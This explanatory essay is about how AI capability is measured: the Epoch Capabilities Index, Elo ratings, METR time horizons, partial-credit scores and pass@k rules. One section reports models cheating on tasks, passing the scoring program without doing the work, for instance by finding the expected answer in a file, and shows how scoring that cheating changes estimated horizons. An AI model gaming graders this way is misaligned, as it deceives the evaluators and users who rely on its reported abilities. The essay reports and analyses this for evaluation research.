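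Data can sometimes show which curve fits better. Lewis recounts that chess ratings moved from the normal curve to the logistic because weaker players beat much stronger ones more often than the normal curve predicted. Detecting this took a great many games between mismatched players. AI benchmark scores near 0 and 100% are too noisy to show which curve is better. Lewis reports that when Ho and colleagues compared the logistic curve with a clipped straight line, the two fitted about equally well, explaining 86.4 and 86.8 per cent of the variation respectively.

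Lewis considers this a fairly minor problem. Most plausible curves are nearly straight in the middle, so changing the curve would alter small gaps between particular models but not the broad picture. ECI values correlate at about 0.97 with the models' ranks, and a chart of progress looks much the same when ranks replace the values.

Lewis is more worried about the assumption that every benchmark has a curve of the same shape, differing only in position and slope. Suppose we double every distance above 150 on the published index, so that 155 becomes 160 and 162 becomes 174, and stretch each benchmark's curve to match. Every predicted score stays the same, so we couldn't use benchmark results to determine which scale is right. Only the rule that all the curves must be logistic excludes the stretched scale. That rule implies that, on every benchmark, going from 27% to 50% takes the same gain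 in capability as going from 73% to 88%. Lewis finds this doubtful in principle, and says that real benchmarks follow the S-shape only approximately and to varying degrees. A method called Mokken scaling doesn't need the rule, but it recovers only an order.

### Ratings from head-to-head contests

Elo ratings, familiar from chess, are calculated from the results of contests between two players. On public sites such as LMArena, the players are language models. A visitor asks a question, gets answers from two models and votes for the better one. Epoch AI explains that the ECI leaves out such ratings because its formula needs scores between 0 and 1.

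Behind Elo lies the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each player a strength s and assumes that

P(A beats B) = s_A/(s_A + s_B)

The odds of A beating B are then s_A to s_B. If A is twice as strong as B, its odds are 2 to 1, and it wins two contests in three. Strengths form a ratio scale, with zero as the strength of a player who always loses. An Elo rating R is 400 times the logarithm (to base 10) of the strength, plus a constant that anyone may choose. In terms of ratings, the same formula becomes

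P(A beats B) = 1/(1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

A lead of 100 points gives odds of 10^(100/400), or about 1.78 to 1, which is a 64% chance of winning. A lead of 400 points gives odds of 10 to 1, or about 91%. (If draws are possible, raters usually count each as half a win, so these percentages become expected scores.) Only differences between ratings matter, so an arena can fix any one model's rating at any number, such as 1,000, without changing any predictions. It is therefore meaningless to say that a model rated 1,400 is 40% better than one rated 1,000. The claim that its odds against any given opponent are ten times as good is meaningful, and it is true if the Bradley-Terry model holds.

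Differences in Elo therefore have a clearer meaning than differences in the ECI. A 100-point gain in Elo multiplies the odds of winning by 1.78 against any opponent. For the ECI, the odds are the share of a benchmark a model gets right divided by the share it gets wrong. A 10-point gain multiplies these odds by about 2.2 on WeirdML and about 8.2 on ARC-AGI, because the two benchmarks have different slopes. If every benchmark had the same slope, the Elo and ECI formulas would differ only in scaling. Lewis points out that one could, with a lot of work, put together a set of benchmarks with equal slopes, which would give the ECI well-defined distances like Elo's. However, those would be distances in the odds of answering benchmark questions correctly. A model that beats another in 99.9% of coding contests has odds of about 1,000 to 1, but he sees no reason to call it 1,000 times better at coding.

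This matters less in chess, because being good at chess is nearly the same thing as winning games. The best chess programs never lose to a human, largely because they never make a clear mistake, but Lewis thinks most people would still hesitate to call them infinitely better.

Votes on language models depend on who votes and what they ask. Suppose half the questions in an arena concern programming and half concern writing. Model A wins 80% of the programming votes against model B and 48% of the writing votes, so it wins 64% overall and leads by 100 points. If more novelists then join the arena and programming falls to a quarter of the questions, A wins 56% overall and its lead shrinks to 42 points, although neither model has changed.

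The gaps also depend on how well voters can tell good answers from bad ones. Lewis imagines two workers, Alice and Bob, with Alice 10 per cent more productive. An employer who can detect differences of 1 per cent will nearly always hire Alice, but one who can detect only differences of 50 per cent will see little difference between them. Ratings based on how often each is hired would therefore show a much wider gap with the first employer than with the second. Similarly, an arena full of experts could show a much wider gap between two models than an arena of casual visitors, even if everyone agrees about what makes an answer good.

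Voters may also prefer longer or better formatted answers regardless of content. One way to adjust for this is to add a style term to the formula. Suppose A leads B by 100 points and usually writes longer answers, and we estimate from votes across all pairs of models that the extra length is worth 40 points. A's adjusted lead is then 60 points, so it should win about 59% of the votes when both answers are equally long. Both leads can be correct, because the 100-point lead predicts which answers these voters will prefer as the models write them, and the 60-point lead predicts which they would prefer if length were equal. Someone choosing a product may want the first, while someone studying the accuracy of the content would probably want the second.

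The Bradley-Terry model also assumes that one strength per player is enough to determine the odds of every match. If A has 2 to 1 odds of beating B, and B has 2 to 1 odds of beating C, then A should have 4 to 1 odds of beating C. This rule fails in contests that work like rock, paper, scissors.

### Whether progress sped up in 2024

Epoch AI says that the ECI is linear, so in theory a jump from 100 to 110 should be as "impressive" as one from 140 to 150. It also holds that a change in the slope of the trend means progress has sped up or slowed down. It cautions that other things people care about need not be linear in ECI points. When Epoch AI launched the index, for instance, 5 points roughly corresponded to a doubling of the time horizon measured by the evaluation organisation METR (the length of task, in skilled-human time, that a model can complete at a stated success rate). With that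 relationship, a steady rise in ECI corresponds to exponential growth in time horizon, so the same progress could appear as a straight line on one chart and a steepening curve on the other.

Lewis thinks that only the order of models is reasonably safe. He cites a puzzle from Ho and colleagues, whose fit suggested that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 was possibly twice as large as the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4, although many people found the later step less impressive. They thought this might be because several notable models had come out between GPT-4 and GPT-5, or because data on the oldest models were thin. Lewis attributes the distances to the assumptions in the formula, so he sees no reason to have expected them to match anyone's impressions. He accepts that some rescalings are worse than others, and that capability is surely closer to linear in the ECI than in the ECI raised to the 250th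 power, but he doesn't think it's close enough to linear to read a change of pace from the chart.

The main case in dispute is an apparent acceleration in 2024. Ho and colleagues fitted two connected straight lines to the best models at each date and estimated from the data where the lines should meet. The best fit put that point at April 2024, with a slope of 0.352 units a year before it and 0.689 after, 1.95 times as steep. In a later analysis, with data going back to December 2021, Epoch AI found a rise of about 8 ECI points a year before April 2024 and about 15 after, but urged caution about estimates from before 2023. Epoch AI notes that the change roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

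Changing the zero or the unit cannot remove this bend, because both slopes stretch by the same factor. A rescaling that stretches some parts of the scale more than others can remove it. The best model in April 2024 scored about 128. If we keep every distance below 128 and halve every distance above it, all models stay in the same order, but progress is 8 points a year before that date and 7.5 after it. Whether AI sped up therefore depends on whether a point above 128 represents the same amount of capability as a point below it.

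Chance is another possible explanation. Ho and colleagues ran their detection method on simulated data in which nothing accelerated, and it detected an acceleration 38% of the time on average. They recommend the method only for flagging possible changes to investigate further.

Lewis offers a different explanation, based on which benchmarks people write. Benchmark designers want tests that separate the best current models, so the tests change as the models do. Around 2024, many new benchmarks appeared, mostly in mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, which reasoning models are good at. Lewis found that, in the ECI's fitted values, benchmarks from 2024 onwards had slopes about 1.5 times as steep, on average, as older ones. When he switched off a setting that shrinks the slope estimates, the factor rose to about 2.

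The formula gives each benchmark its own slope, so steeper benchmarks don't by themselves make progress look faster. But progress can appear to speed up if the new benchmarks also measure something different. Suppose models gained 8 points a year in recalling facts and 15 in reasoning, both at a steady rate throughout the period. If the tests up to 2024 mainly measured recall and the later ones mainly measured reasoning, an index joining them could rise by about 8 points a year and then by about 15, although neither skill had sped up. The joint fit might not reveal this, because old models score near zero on the new tests and new models score near 100% on the old ones, so few informative scores connect the old tests to the new ones.

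Lewis calls this argument far from conclusive. His account would explain the steeper slopes, but they have other possible causes. The newer benchmarks may separate models better, and the formula may correctly allow for that. Or the older benchmarks may only look less steep because most of the models in the data are recent and score near the top of them. His cutoff at 2024 was arbitrary, and he had to look up some of the release dates himself.

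Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared the ECI with three other measures: the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index built from mathematics questions, and an index built from WeirdML. It fitted eight kinds of curve to each measure, from a straight line to one that reaches infinity at a finite date, and judged each curve by how well it predicted later models left out of the fit. For three of the four measures, a pair of straight lines did best, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. The reasoning line started higher and rose about two to three times as fast. On WeirdML, a single straight line did best.

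This is better evidence than the original two-line fit, because a bend caused by noise would tend to predict later models badly. A company that releases ten small upgrades instead of one large one adds more points to the chart, which can look like faster progress. The analysts therefore repeated the analysis with values interpolated for every day, and the main conclusions held.

It is weaker evidence against Lewis's account, as his essay argues. Only one of the benchmarks he counts in the mathematics index dates from before 2024, and its slope is about 30 to 40% lower than those of the later ones. He argues that METR's tasks also combine a group of very short tasks with a group of longer ones, and that the two groups meet near the point where the trend bends. WeirdML, the only measure that shows no bend, is a single benchmark with a low slope. So all four results are roughly what he would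 expect if changing the tests caused the acceleration.

They would also fit if training for reasoning had sped up progress in some areas and not in others. WeirdML allows only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and Epoch AI suggests that developers haven't focused their recent training on such conditions. WeirdML also has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, too little to rule out an acceleration. Epoch AI adds that the three measures that do show an acceleration concentrate on programming and mathematics, which are easier to train for because a computer can check the answers. Even if the acceleration is real, it may not extend to work that is harder to check.

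The evidence supports the claim that the best models improved faster after early 2024 on the tests that make up the ECI, but it is not enough to establish the broader claim that AI capability accelerated. One useful test would be to give models from the whole period the same tasks, with enough easy and hard ones that neither the oldest nor the newest models score near 0 or 100%. Epoch AI names the shortage of benchmarks with such a wide range of difficulty as the main limit on its analysis. Its September 2026 figures, 14 points a year for reasoning models and 6 for the others, come from the same index, so they can show that the trend has continued but not whether the tests caused the apparent acceleration.

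## Success rates and task length in time horizons

METR introduced the time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which METR predicts the model will succeed half the time. Time horizons are measured in hours, whereas a point on the Epoch Capabilities Index has no everyday meaning. Hours form a ratio scale, so a 12-hour horizon is one and a half times as long as an 8-hour one.

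Time horizons are measured in hours of skilled human work. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page with the organisation's current results, warns against reading a horizon as the time a model can work on its own. Models are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. METR counts only work that can't easily be split among people, such as debugging a complex system where each repair exposes the next fault. A thousand one-hour problems don't make a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could do them at the same time.

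### Whose hours they are

METR measures how long a task takes by paying people to do it and timing them. These people work in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, have about five years of experience on average, and mostly attended one of the world's top 100 universities. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI, and they have never seen the project before. METR therefore compares a two-hour task to what a new hire or freelancer could finish in two hours. Someone who already knew the code would probably need less time.

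If several people complete a task, METR takes the geometric mean of their times. If one person needs 1 hour and another needs 4, this is √(1 × 4) = 2 hours, while the ordinary average is 2.5. One of the original paper's main authors, writing for METR, estimates that ordinary averages would be about 25 per cent higher across the suite. METR also leaves out the times of people who failed, because they often failed for reasons that had little to do with the task. Treating a person who gives up after six hours as evidence that the task takes more than six would increase the estimated task lengths. The same author thinks that different conventions like these could change the horizons by a factor of more than 1.25.

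In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin objects that METR's results rest on a very small and biased sample of its own peers. If another group did every task in half the time, every horizon would halve, but the ratio between any two models' horizons would stay the same. The objection therefore weakens the estimates in hours more than the comparisons between models, unless the bias is larger for some tasks than for others.

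For some tasks METR has no successful human attempt, so a researcher estimates the time, sometimes with an expert's help. METR compared such estimates with measured times where it had both, and about 80 per cent of the estimates were within a factor of 4 of the task's "true" length. A task estimated at 12 hours could therefore easily take 3 hours or 48. Times from single human attempts were somewhat more accurate, with 80 per cent within a factor of about 3.

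### From passes and failures to a horizon

The suite that METR used in early 2026 has about 230 tasks, from one second to more than 20 hours long. A model attempts each task several times, typically six to eight, and each attempt counts as a pass or a failure. A program then fits a curve to that model's results:

p(t) = σ(β(ln h − ln t)) = 1/(1 + (t/h)^β)

- t is the length of the task in human working time, and p(t) is the model's predicted chance of passing it.
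- h is the length at which this chance is 50%.
- β is the slope, which sets how quickly the chance falls as tasks get longer. Doubling the length divides the odds of success by 2^β, so the odds halve if β is 1 and fall by a factor of about 1.4 if β is 0.5.

The link function σ is the same logistic curve as in the ECI, but METR bases a task's difficulty on how long humans take to complete it rather than on the models' scores. The program chooses the h and β that make the observed passes and failures most likely. It gives less weight to each task in a large family of similar tasks, so 16 versions of one problem count as much as 4 unrelated problems.

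Solving the formula for t gives the horizon at any success rate p:

p-horizon = h(1/p − 1)^(1/β)

At 50%, the bracket equals 1 and the horizon is h. At 80%, the horizon is h(1/4)^(1/β). In March 2026, METR published a 50% horizon of about 12 hours and an 80% horizon of roughly 70 minutes for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, so β is about 0.6.

Two models can swap ranks when their horizons are measured at a different success rate. Suppose model A has h = 12 hours and β = 0.5, while model B has h = 8 hours and β = 1. At 50%, A's horizon is 12 hours and B's is 8 hours. At 80%, A's horizon is 12 × (1/4)² hours, or 45 minutes, and B's is 8 × 1/4 = 2 hours.

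| Length of task | A's chance of success | B's chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| 45 minutes | 80% | 91% |
| 2 hours | 71% | 80% |
| 5 hours 20 minutes | 60% | 60% |
| 8 hours | 55% | 50% |
| 12 hours | 50% | 40% |
| 40 hours | 35% | 17% |

The curves cross at 60%, so A has the longer horizon at success rates below that and B has the longer horizon above it. A buyer who can easily check the work and discard failures may want A for the long tasks. A buyer who needs the work to be right most of the time would do better with B. Some jobs are worth automating only at a success rate of 98% or more, and neither model comes close to that at any task length in the table.

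A reversal like this requires the slopes to differ. If every model has the same β, then (1/p − 1)^(1/β) is the same for all of them, and A's horizon is one and a half times B's at every success rate. METR tested several versions of its statistical model by predicting results on task families it had left out of the fit, and the version with one slope for all models predicted best. So when two fitted curves cross, the cause may be noise in the slopes. But that version rules out reversals by assumption, so we can't use it to test whether some models really are steadier than others.

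The 80% horizon isn't measured independently, because two numbers describe the whole curve. If a model improves on very hard tasks, the curve may become flatter and its 80% horizon may fall. Horizons at higher success rates are even harder to measure. According to the author writing for METR, a 99% horizon would need about 300 highly varied tasks in each band of lengths, and nearly all of them would have to work properly. If 2% of the tasks were broken, no model could score above 98%, and every model's 99% horizon would come out as zero.

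Even the 50% rate can mislead a customer who repeatedly needs the same task done, because it is an average across tasks. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, a GPT-5 agent with a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes always passed about a third of the tasks, never passed another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

### Claude Opus 4.6 under other choices

By March 2026 METR was running out of tasks that were hard enough. None of its tasks took more than 30 hours, and Claude Opus 4.6 passed many of the long ones. A strong model's curve then falls to 50% near the end of the data, at a point that depends largely on the curve's slope. For example, if a model passes 75% of its attempts at 4-hour tasks and there is little evidence from longer ones, a curve through that point with a slope of 1 reaches 50% at 12 hours. With a slope of 0.5, it reaches 50% at 36 hours.

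METR studied how much such choices matter after finding an error in its own program. The program penalised steep slopes (a common statistical technique called regularisation), which made all the curves slightly too flat and strong models' 50% horizons too long. The correction on 3 March lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20 per cent. METR called the penalty a mistake, so the old values were errors rather than the result of a different convention.

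The slope also explains why better results can lower a model's 50% horizon. Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes failed tasks that take people only a few minutes. A steep logistic curve gives such failures almost no probability, so the program fits a flatter one. When METR edited the data so that the model passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, the model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while its 80% horizon almost doubled, to more than 2 hours.

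METR then tried other curves, including some that allow for an occasional failure on an easy task. For recent models, the reasonable alternatives lowered the 50% horizon by up to 35 per cent and raised the 80% horizon by up to 100 per cent. METR's standard curve can therefore seem to overstate or understate the models' abilities, depending on which of these figures is quoted alone.

About 15 per cent of the tasks are public, so a developer could have trained on them. When METR used only the private tasks, most models' 50% horizons changed by no more than 5 to 10 per cent, but that of Claude Opus 4.6 fell from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Almost all of this drop of nearly five hours came from RE-Bench, five machine-learning tasks in which the aim is to optimise something. Claude Opus 4.5 had never succeeded on one of them, and Opus 4.6 always did. Anthropic told METR that it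 had not trained on the public tasks, and simple checks by METR found no sign that the model had memorised the RE-Bench ones. METR suspects that the model is just good at optimisation.

The human times are also noisy. The tasks with the longest listed times probably include many whose times are too high, just as the top scorers in an exam include many who were lucky that day. This makes the strongest models' 50% horizons too long. METR estimated the effect by adding more noise to the times, measuring how the horizons changed, and extrapolating back to zero noise. This cut the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 by about a third, but METR stresses that the method is very uncertain and that it can't rule out any reduction from zero to 60%. A cruder check, capping every task at 8 hours, lowered recent models' horizons by only 10 to 15%.

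The table gives the results for Claude Opus 4.6. The values marked "about" follow from percentages that METR published.

| Choice | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Standard curve, all tasks | 11 h 59 min | about 1 h 10 min |
| One slope for all models | about 8 h 20 min | about 1 h 35 min |
| Private tasks only | 7 h 11 min | about 50 min |
| Adjusted for noise in human times | 7 h 38 min | 1 h 16 min |
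| Private tasks only, adjusted for noise | 5 h 20 min | 1 h 1 min |

METR answers the worry that these choices undermine its results by saying that most of the alternatives stay within its published intervals. Cotra (2026) reports in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the interval for Claude Opus 4.6 runs from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra works at METR and says she doesn't take the 12-hour figure literally. METR computes the interval by redrawing the task families, tasks and attempts at random many times and refitting the curve each time. The interval therefore reflects which tasks happen to be in the suite, which METR considers the largest source of uncertainty, often a factor of 2 in either direction.

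The reply is a fair defence of the intervals, but it is less reassuring about the single number people quote. Random error could move the horizon in either direction, while nearly all the alternatives lower the 50% figure. The interval also leaves out the noise in the human times. With private tasks and the adjustment for noise, the standard curve gives a horizon at the bottom of the interval, and two of the other curves give 5 hours 9 minutes and 5 hours 13 minutes, just below it. Those figures combine two choices that lower the result, and METR has little confidence in the size of the noise adjustment. Still, if I had to bet, I would expect a repeat with better data to give a 50% horizon below 12 hours and an 80% horizon above 70 minutes.

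### Attempts in which the model cheats

A model can sometimes pass the scoring program without doing the task, for instance by finding the expected answer in a file. METR searches the attempts for such cases by hand and with language models, and human reviewers decide whether to change the score. For OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, this decision affected the estimate more than any choice of curve. In June 2026 METR gave three values for the model's 50% horizon, 11.3 hours, 71 hours and more than 270 hours, depending on how it scored the attempts in which the model cheated. METR did not consider these figures robust.

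A hypothetical example shows why the values can differ so much. Suppose that in 100 attempts at 11-hour tasks, a model passes 50 honestly, cheats in 30 and fails 20. Its success rate is 50% if cheating counts as failure, 71% if we exclude the attempts with cheating, and 80% if cheating counts as success. With a slope of 0.6, these rates give horizons of 11, 51 and 111 hours. The curve is so flat that raising the success rate by 30 percentage points multiplies the horizon by 10.

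Counting cheating as success measures how well a model gets past the scoring program, which few users want to know. The other two rules are easier to defend, but each relies on an assumption about how the model would have done without cheating. Counting cheating as failure assumes that the model would have failed every time. Excluding those attempts assumes that it would have done as well on them as on the rest, which is doubtful if it cheats mostly when it is stuck. Closing the loopholes and rerunning the tasks would give a better answer than either rule.

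More tasks would also help. The two higher values for GPT-5.6 Sol are far longer than the longest task in the suite, and METR has warned on its results page since May 2026 that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. All three values put the horizon above 11 hours, but the claim that the model can do a week's work depends on the scoring rule.

### Other kinds of work

METR's tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (July 2025) applied the method to nine existing benchmarks. The best models at the time had horizons of roughly 50 to 200 minutes on science questions, competition mathematics and programming. Their horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter on tasks that required operating a computer through its screen. The developers of OSWorld, one of the computer-use benchmarks, had found that inaccurate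 mouse clicks caused 75% of failures, so a model could fail even after choosing the right action.

These levels are now out of date, but the comparison shows that "a two-hour horizon" means little unless the type of task is specified. The human times were also based on different kinds of people. For one software benchmark, they were estimates for an engineer who knew the code. For a mathematics contest, METR worked out times for a student who would score about 10 out of 15. For OSWorld, METR divided the human times by the human success rate of 72%, which lengthened every task by 38%, although it ignores human failures in its own suite. These differences are too small to explain a gap of 40 times or more, but they could easily change the order of two domains with similar horizons.

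A time horizon is not meaningful in domains where task length barely predicts difficulty. A question about a long film, for example, may concern only a few moments in it. Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 82% of questions correctly about videos shorter than two minutes and 67% about videos of 30 to 60 minutes. Extending that gentle decline would put its 50% horizon beyond 1,000 minutes of video. When scores fall this slowly with length, β in the formula is close to zero, and the power 1/β turns tiny changes in the scores into enormous changes in the horizon. METR suggests reporting the percentage score in such cases. It found a similar problem with SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance programming jobs, where the price of a job did not predict whether OpenAI's o1 could do it.

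### Whether the growth trend survives better than the levels

The original paper estimated that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. The author writing for METR considers this trend more important than any one model's horizon. The trend is also easier to trust, because if every human time is too long by the same factor, every horizon is too long by that factor and the doubling time stays the same. Even an error in the latest horizon matters less than it seems to. If horizons double every four months, cutting a model's horizon from 12 hours to 7 hours 38 minutes moves the trend back by less than three months.

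The trend is less reliable if the errors grow with the length of the task. Suppose horizons rise from 1 to 16 hours in 16 months, which is four doublings, or one every four months. If the tasks listed at 16 hours really take 8, there were only three doublings, or one about every 5.3 months. Human times for most of the longer tasks are estimated rather than measured, and METR's Tom Cunningham has pointed out that errors in these estimates could distort the apparent acceleration in 2025.

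Changing the tasks has already changed the trend somewhat. When METR enlarged its suite in January 2026, the horizons of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35 and 57 per cent, and that of GPT-5 rose by 55 per cent. The doubling time for models since 2023 changed less, falling by about a fifth from 165 to 131 days (METR, 2026). That change still matters in a forecast, because over three years horizons would grow about 100-fold at the slower rate and about 330-fold at the faster one.

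In November 2026 METR published another update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which adds much longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, gives a horizon of about one working week for recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and a doubling time of about 3.6 months. These figures support the claim that rapid growth continued beyond the range of the old suite. The update also includes tasks that require judgment. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the evaluations useful, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

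Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that data from inside AI companies show much shorter horizons than METR's chart suggests, and slower growth at the 80% level. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives some of the figures. From March to October, its agents' estimated success rate rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks that take humans two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks that take four to eight hours.

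Fitting METR's curve to those two pairs of figures, with each band placed at its geometric midpoint, gives rough estimates of the horizons. The 50% horizon rises from about 50 minutes to about 2 hours 13 minutes, doubling every five months. The 80% horizon rises only from about 13 to about 16 minutes, because the slope falls from 1 to about 0.66. Each curve is fitted to only two points, and both 80% values lie well outside the range of task lengths that the figures cover. But the calculation shows that if the slope changes over time, the growth trend can depend on the success rate, as a ranking of two models can.

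The gap in levels between OpenAI's tasks and METR's is harder to interpret because an hour of work may mean something different in each. If OpenAI's estimates assume a researcher who knows the company's code, its four-hour tasks might take one of METR's contractors much longer. The kind of work also matters. OpenAI's agents succeeded on their own in 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but in 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that run its models.

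## Scoring rules, repeated attempts and judges

Besides choosing how to score cheating, as METR did, evaluators have to decide how much credit to give unfinished work, how many attempts a system gets, and whom they trust to judge the results.

### Credit for unfinished work

Suppose an office task has 20 steps, and an assistant gets each step right independently with probability p. On average it gets a fraction p of the steps right, but it gets the whole task right with probability p²⁰.

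| Accuracy per step | Average share of steps right | Whole tasks right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 50% | 0.0001% |
| 0.70 | 70% | 0.08% |
| 0.80 | 80% | 1.2% |
| 0.90 | 90% | 12% |
| 0.95 | 95% | 36% |
| 0.98 | 98% | 67% |

Raising the accuracy of each step from 0.90 to 0.95 adds 5 points if the score is the share of steps that are correct. It adds 24 points if all 20 steps must be correct and errors are independent. Which rule suits a customer depends on the work. If the steps are 20 invoices to enter, 19 correct ones are worth nearly as much as 20. If they are 20 figures on a tax return, one wrong figure may spoil the whole return.

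The benchmark OSWorld 2.0 reports both kinds of score. It has 108 tasks on a simulated office computer, such as filing an expense claim from receipts, emails and bank records, and the median task takes a skilled person about 1.6 hours. According to *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), by the research group XLANG Lab, the original OSWorld counted only passes and failures. That was too coarse for long tasks, because an agent that did nothing got the same zero as one that missed only the final check. The new version inspects the computer's final state against about 27 checkpoints per task. If sᵢ is the share of credit earned on task i and there are N tasks, the two scores, as *RSIAgent* (2026) defines them, are

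partial score = 100 × (s₁ + … + s_N)/N

full completion = 100 × (number of tasks with sᵢ = 1)/N

The best system at the benchmark's launch, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, completed 20.6% of the tasks and had a partial score of 54.8%. It therefore earned an average of (54.8 − 20.6)/(100 − 20.6), or 43%, of the credit on the tasks it didn't complete. The 20-step example is a poor guide to these results. If every task had 27 independent and equally hard checkpoints, a system would need to pass about 94% of them to complete 20.6% of the tasks, far more than the partial score of 54.8%. But some tasks are much harder than others, and one early mistake can cause several checkpoints to fail, so nobody can calculate either score from the other.

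OpenAI's September 2026 announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports a partial score of 72.6% for the model on OSWorld 2.0. That score is compatible with any full completion rate from zero to 72.6%, so it doesn't show that the success rate rose from 20.6% in June to 72.6%. It also comes from a later release of the benchmark and covers only the tasks that work without internet access, which *RSIAgent* puts at 82 of the 108. Claude Opus 4.8's partial score of 54.8% is a closer comparison, though it covers all 108 tasks in the earlier release. A better one is the 65.7% in OpenAI's own table for GPT-5.6 Sol, which was scored under the same rule on the same subset. Epoch AI charts full completion for this benchmark, so its figures can't be compared directly with OpenAI's partial scores.

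The gap between partial scores and completion rates remains wide for recent systems. Steel.dev, a site that collects benchmark results, lists a partial score of 73.0% and a completion rate of 28.25% for an agent from Simular, and 77.9% and 41.7% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. Both companies reported their own results, and Anthropic had modified the tasks and the grading, so the two systems aren't directly comparable. On another computer-use benchmark, *CLASHarness* (2026), GPT-6 Astra has the highest pass rate, 28.7%, and its mean score is 66.8%.

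The choice of rule can also change which model scores higher. In XLANG Lab's results, Claude Opus 4.7 completed 18.2% of the tasks and GPT-5.5 completed 13.0%, but GPT-5.5 had the higher partial score, 49.5% to 48.9%. Neither lead is secure, since even the larger one, about 5 percentage points, is only five or six tasks out of 108. A customer who pays only for finished work would look at the completion rates, while one whose staff will finish the work might prefer the partial scores.

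### Abilities that seemed to appear suddenly

All-or-nothing scoring can make gradual progress look sudden. If five successive models get 50, 70, 80, 90 and 95% of steps right, we would expect them to complete about 0, 0, 1, 12 and 36 out of 100 twenty-step tasks. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei et al., 2022) collected real results with a similar pattern, and called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. Such abilities would matter for safety because it is hard to prepare for an ability that appears without warning.

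Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the scoring rule had created many of these jumps. When they scored GPT-3 models' arithmetic answers by their distance from the correct string of digits, instead of requiring an exact match, the seemingly abrupt improvement became smooth. With larger test sets, they also found that the small models' exact-match scores were low but above chance. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of tasks, more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two scoring rules, neither of which gives partial credit.

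Jason Wei answered that an exact match is often what people want. Someone who asks for a sum has little use for an answer that is off by one, and any partial credit for it would be arbitrary. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du et al., 2024) then reported jumps that smoother scoring did not remove. On some tasks, models stayed near chance until their training loss (their average error in predicting text) fell below a certain level. Also in 2024, Schaeffer and other colleagues studied why scores on multiple-choice tests are so hard to forecast. Part of their answer was that the score depends on how much probability a model gives to each wrong option as well as to the right one.

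The scoring rule therefore explains many of the early cases, though probably not all of them. Even where it explains a jump, the jump still matters to anyone who needs whole tasks done, because a rise in accuracy from 80% to 95% per step takes the completion rate from about 1% to 36%. The 2023 argument undermines the inference that something abrupt happened inside the model. It also undermines the inference that nobody could have predicted the change, since someone who had tracked accuracy per step would have had a good chance of doing so.

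### One success or every success

Imagine two systems that both succeed on 50% of their attempts. The erratic system has an even chance on every task. The steady system always passes half of the tasks and always fails the other half. A single attempt per task can't tell them apart, so evaluators repeat each task and use one of two further rules. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all k succeed. If a system has a chance pᵢ of passing task i on each independent attempt, then

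pass@k = average over tasks of 1 − (1 − pᵢ)^k

pass^k = average over tasks of pᵢ^k

| Rule | Erratic system | Steady system |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 50% | 50% |
| At least one success in four (pass@4) | 94% | 50% |
| Four successes in four (pass^4) | 6% | 50% |

Pass@k suits work in which a program can check each attempt and discard the failures. Without such a check, the single-attempt rate is more suitable. Pass^k suits a system that does the same job repeatedly with nobody watching, such as one that processes refund requests. For a rule that a system must never break, even a low violation rate per attempt can be too high. If each conversation has a 1% chance of a violation, the chance of at least one violation in 100 conversations is about 63%.

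Pass^k applies to repeated attempts at the same task. If a customer brings four different tasks, picked at random, either system has only a 6% chance of completing all four. The steady system's advantage is that the customer can learn which tasks it fails and give those to someone else.

To estimate these rates, an evaluator runs a task n times and counts the successes, c. Pass^k is then the share of all possible groups of k runs in which every run succeeded, and pass@k is the share with at least one success:

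pass^k = C(c, k)/C(n, k)

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k)/C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs out of n. With 3 successes in 5 runs, there are 10 possible pairs. Three pairs contain two successes, so pass^2 is 30%. One pair contains two failures, so pass@2 is 90%. Squaring the observed success rate of 60% would give 36% for pass^2, but this method overstates the true value on average.

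OpenAI's announcement has a real example from SRE-Bench, which tests whether models can work out the logic of a program without its source code. GPT-6 Astra solved 88.0% of the tasks in a single attempt and 99.2% within four attempts. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 55.9% in one attempt and 68.7% within four. If Sol had the same chance of solving every task, it would have solved about 96% within four attempts. It failed all four attempts on nearly a third of the tasks, so it is much closer to the steady system than to the erratic one.

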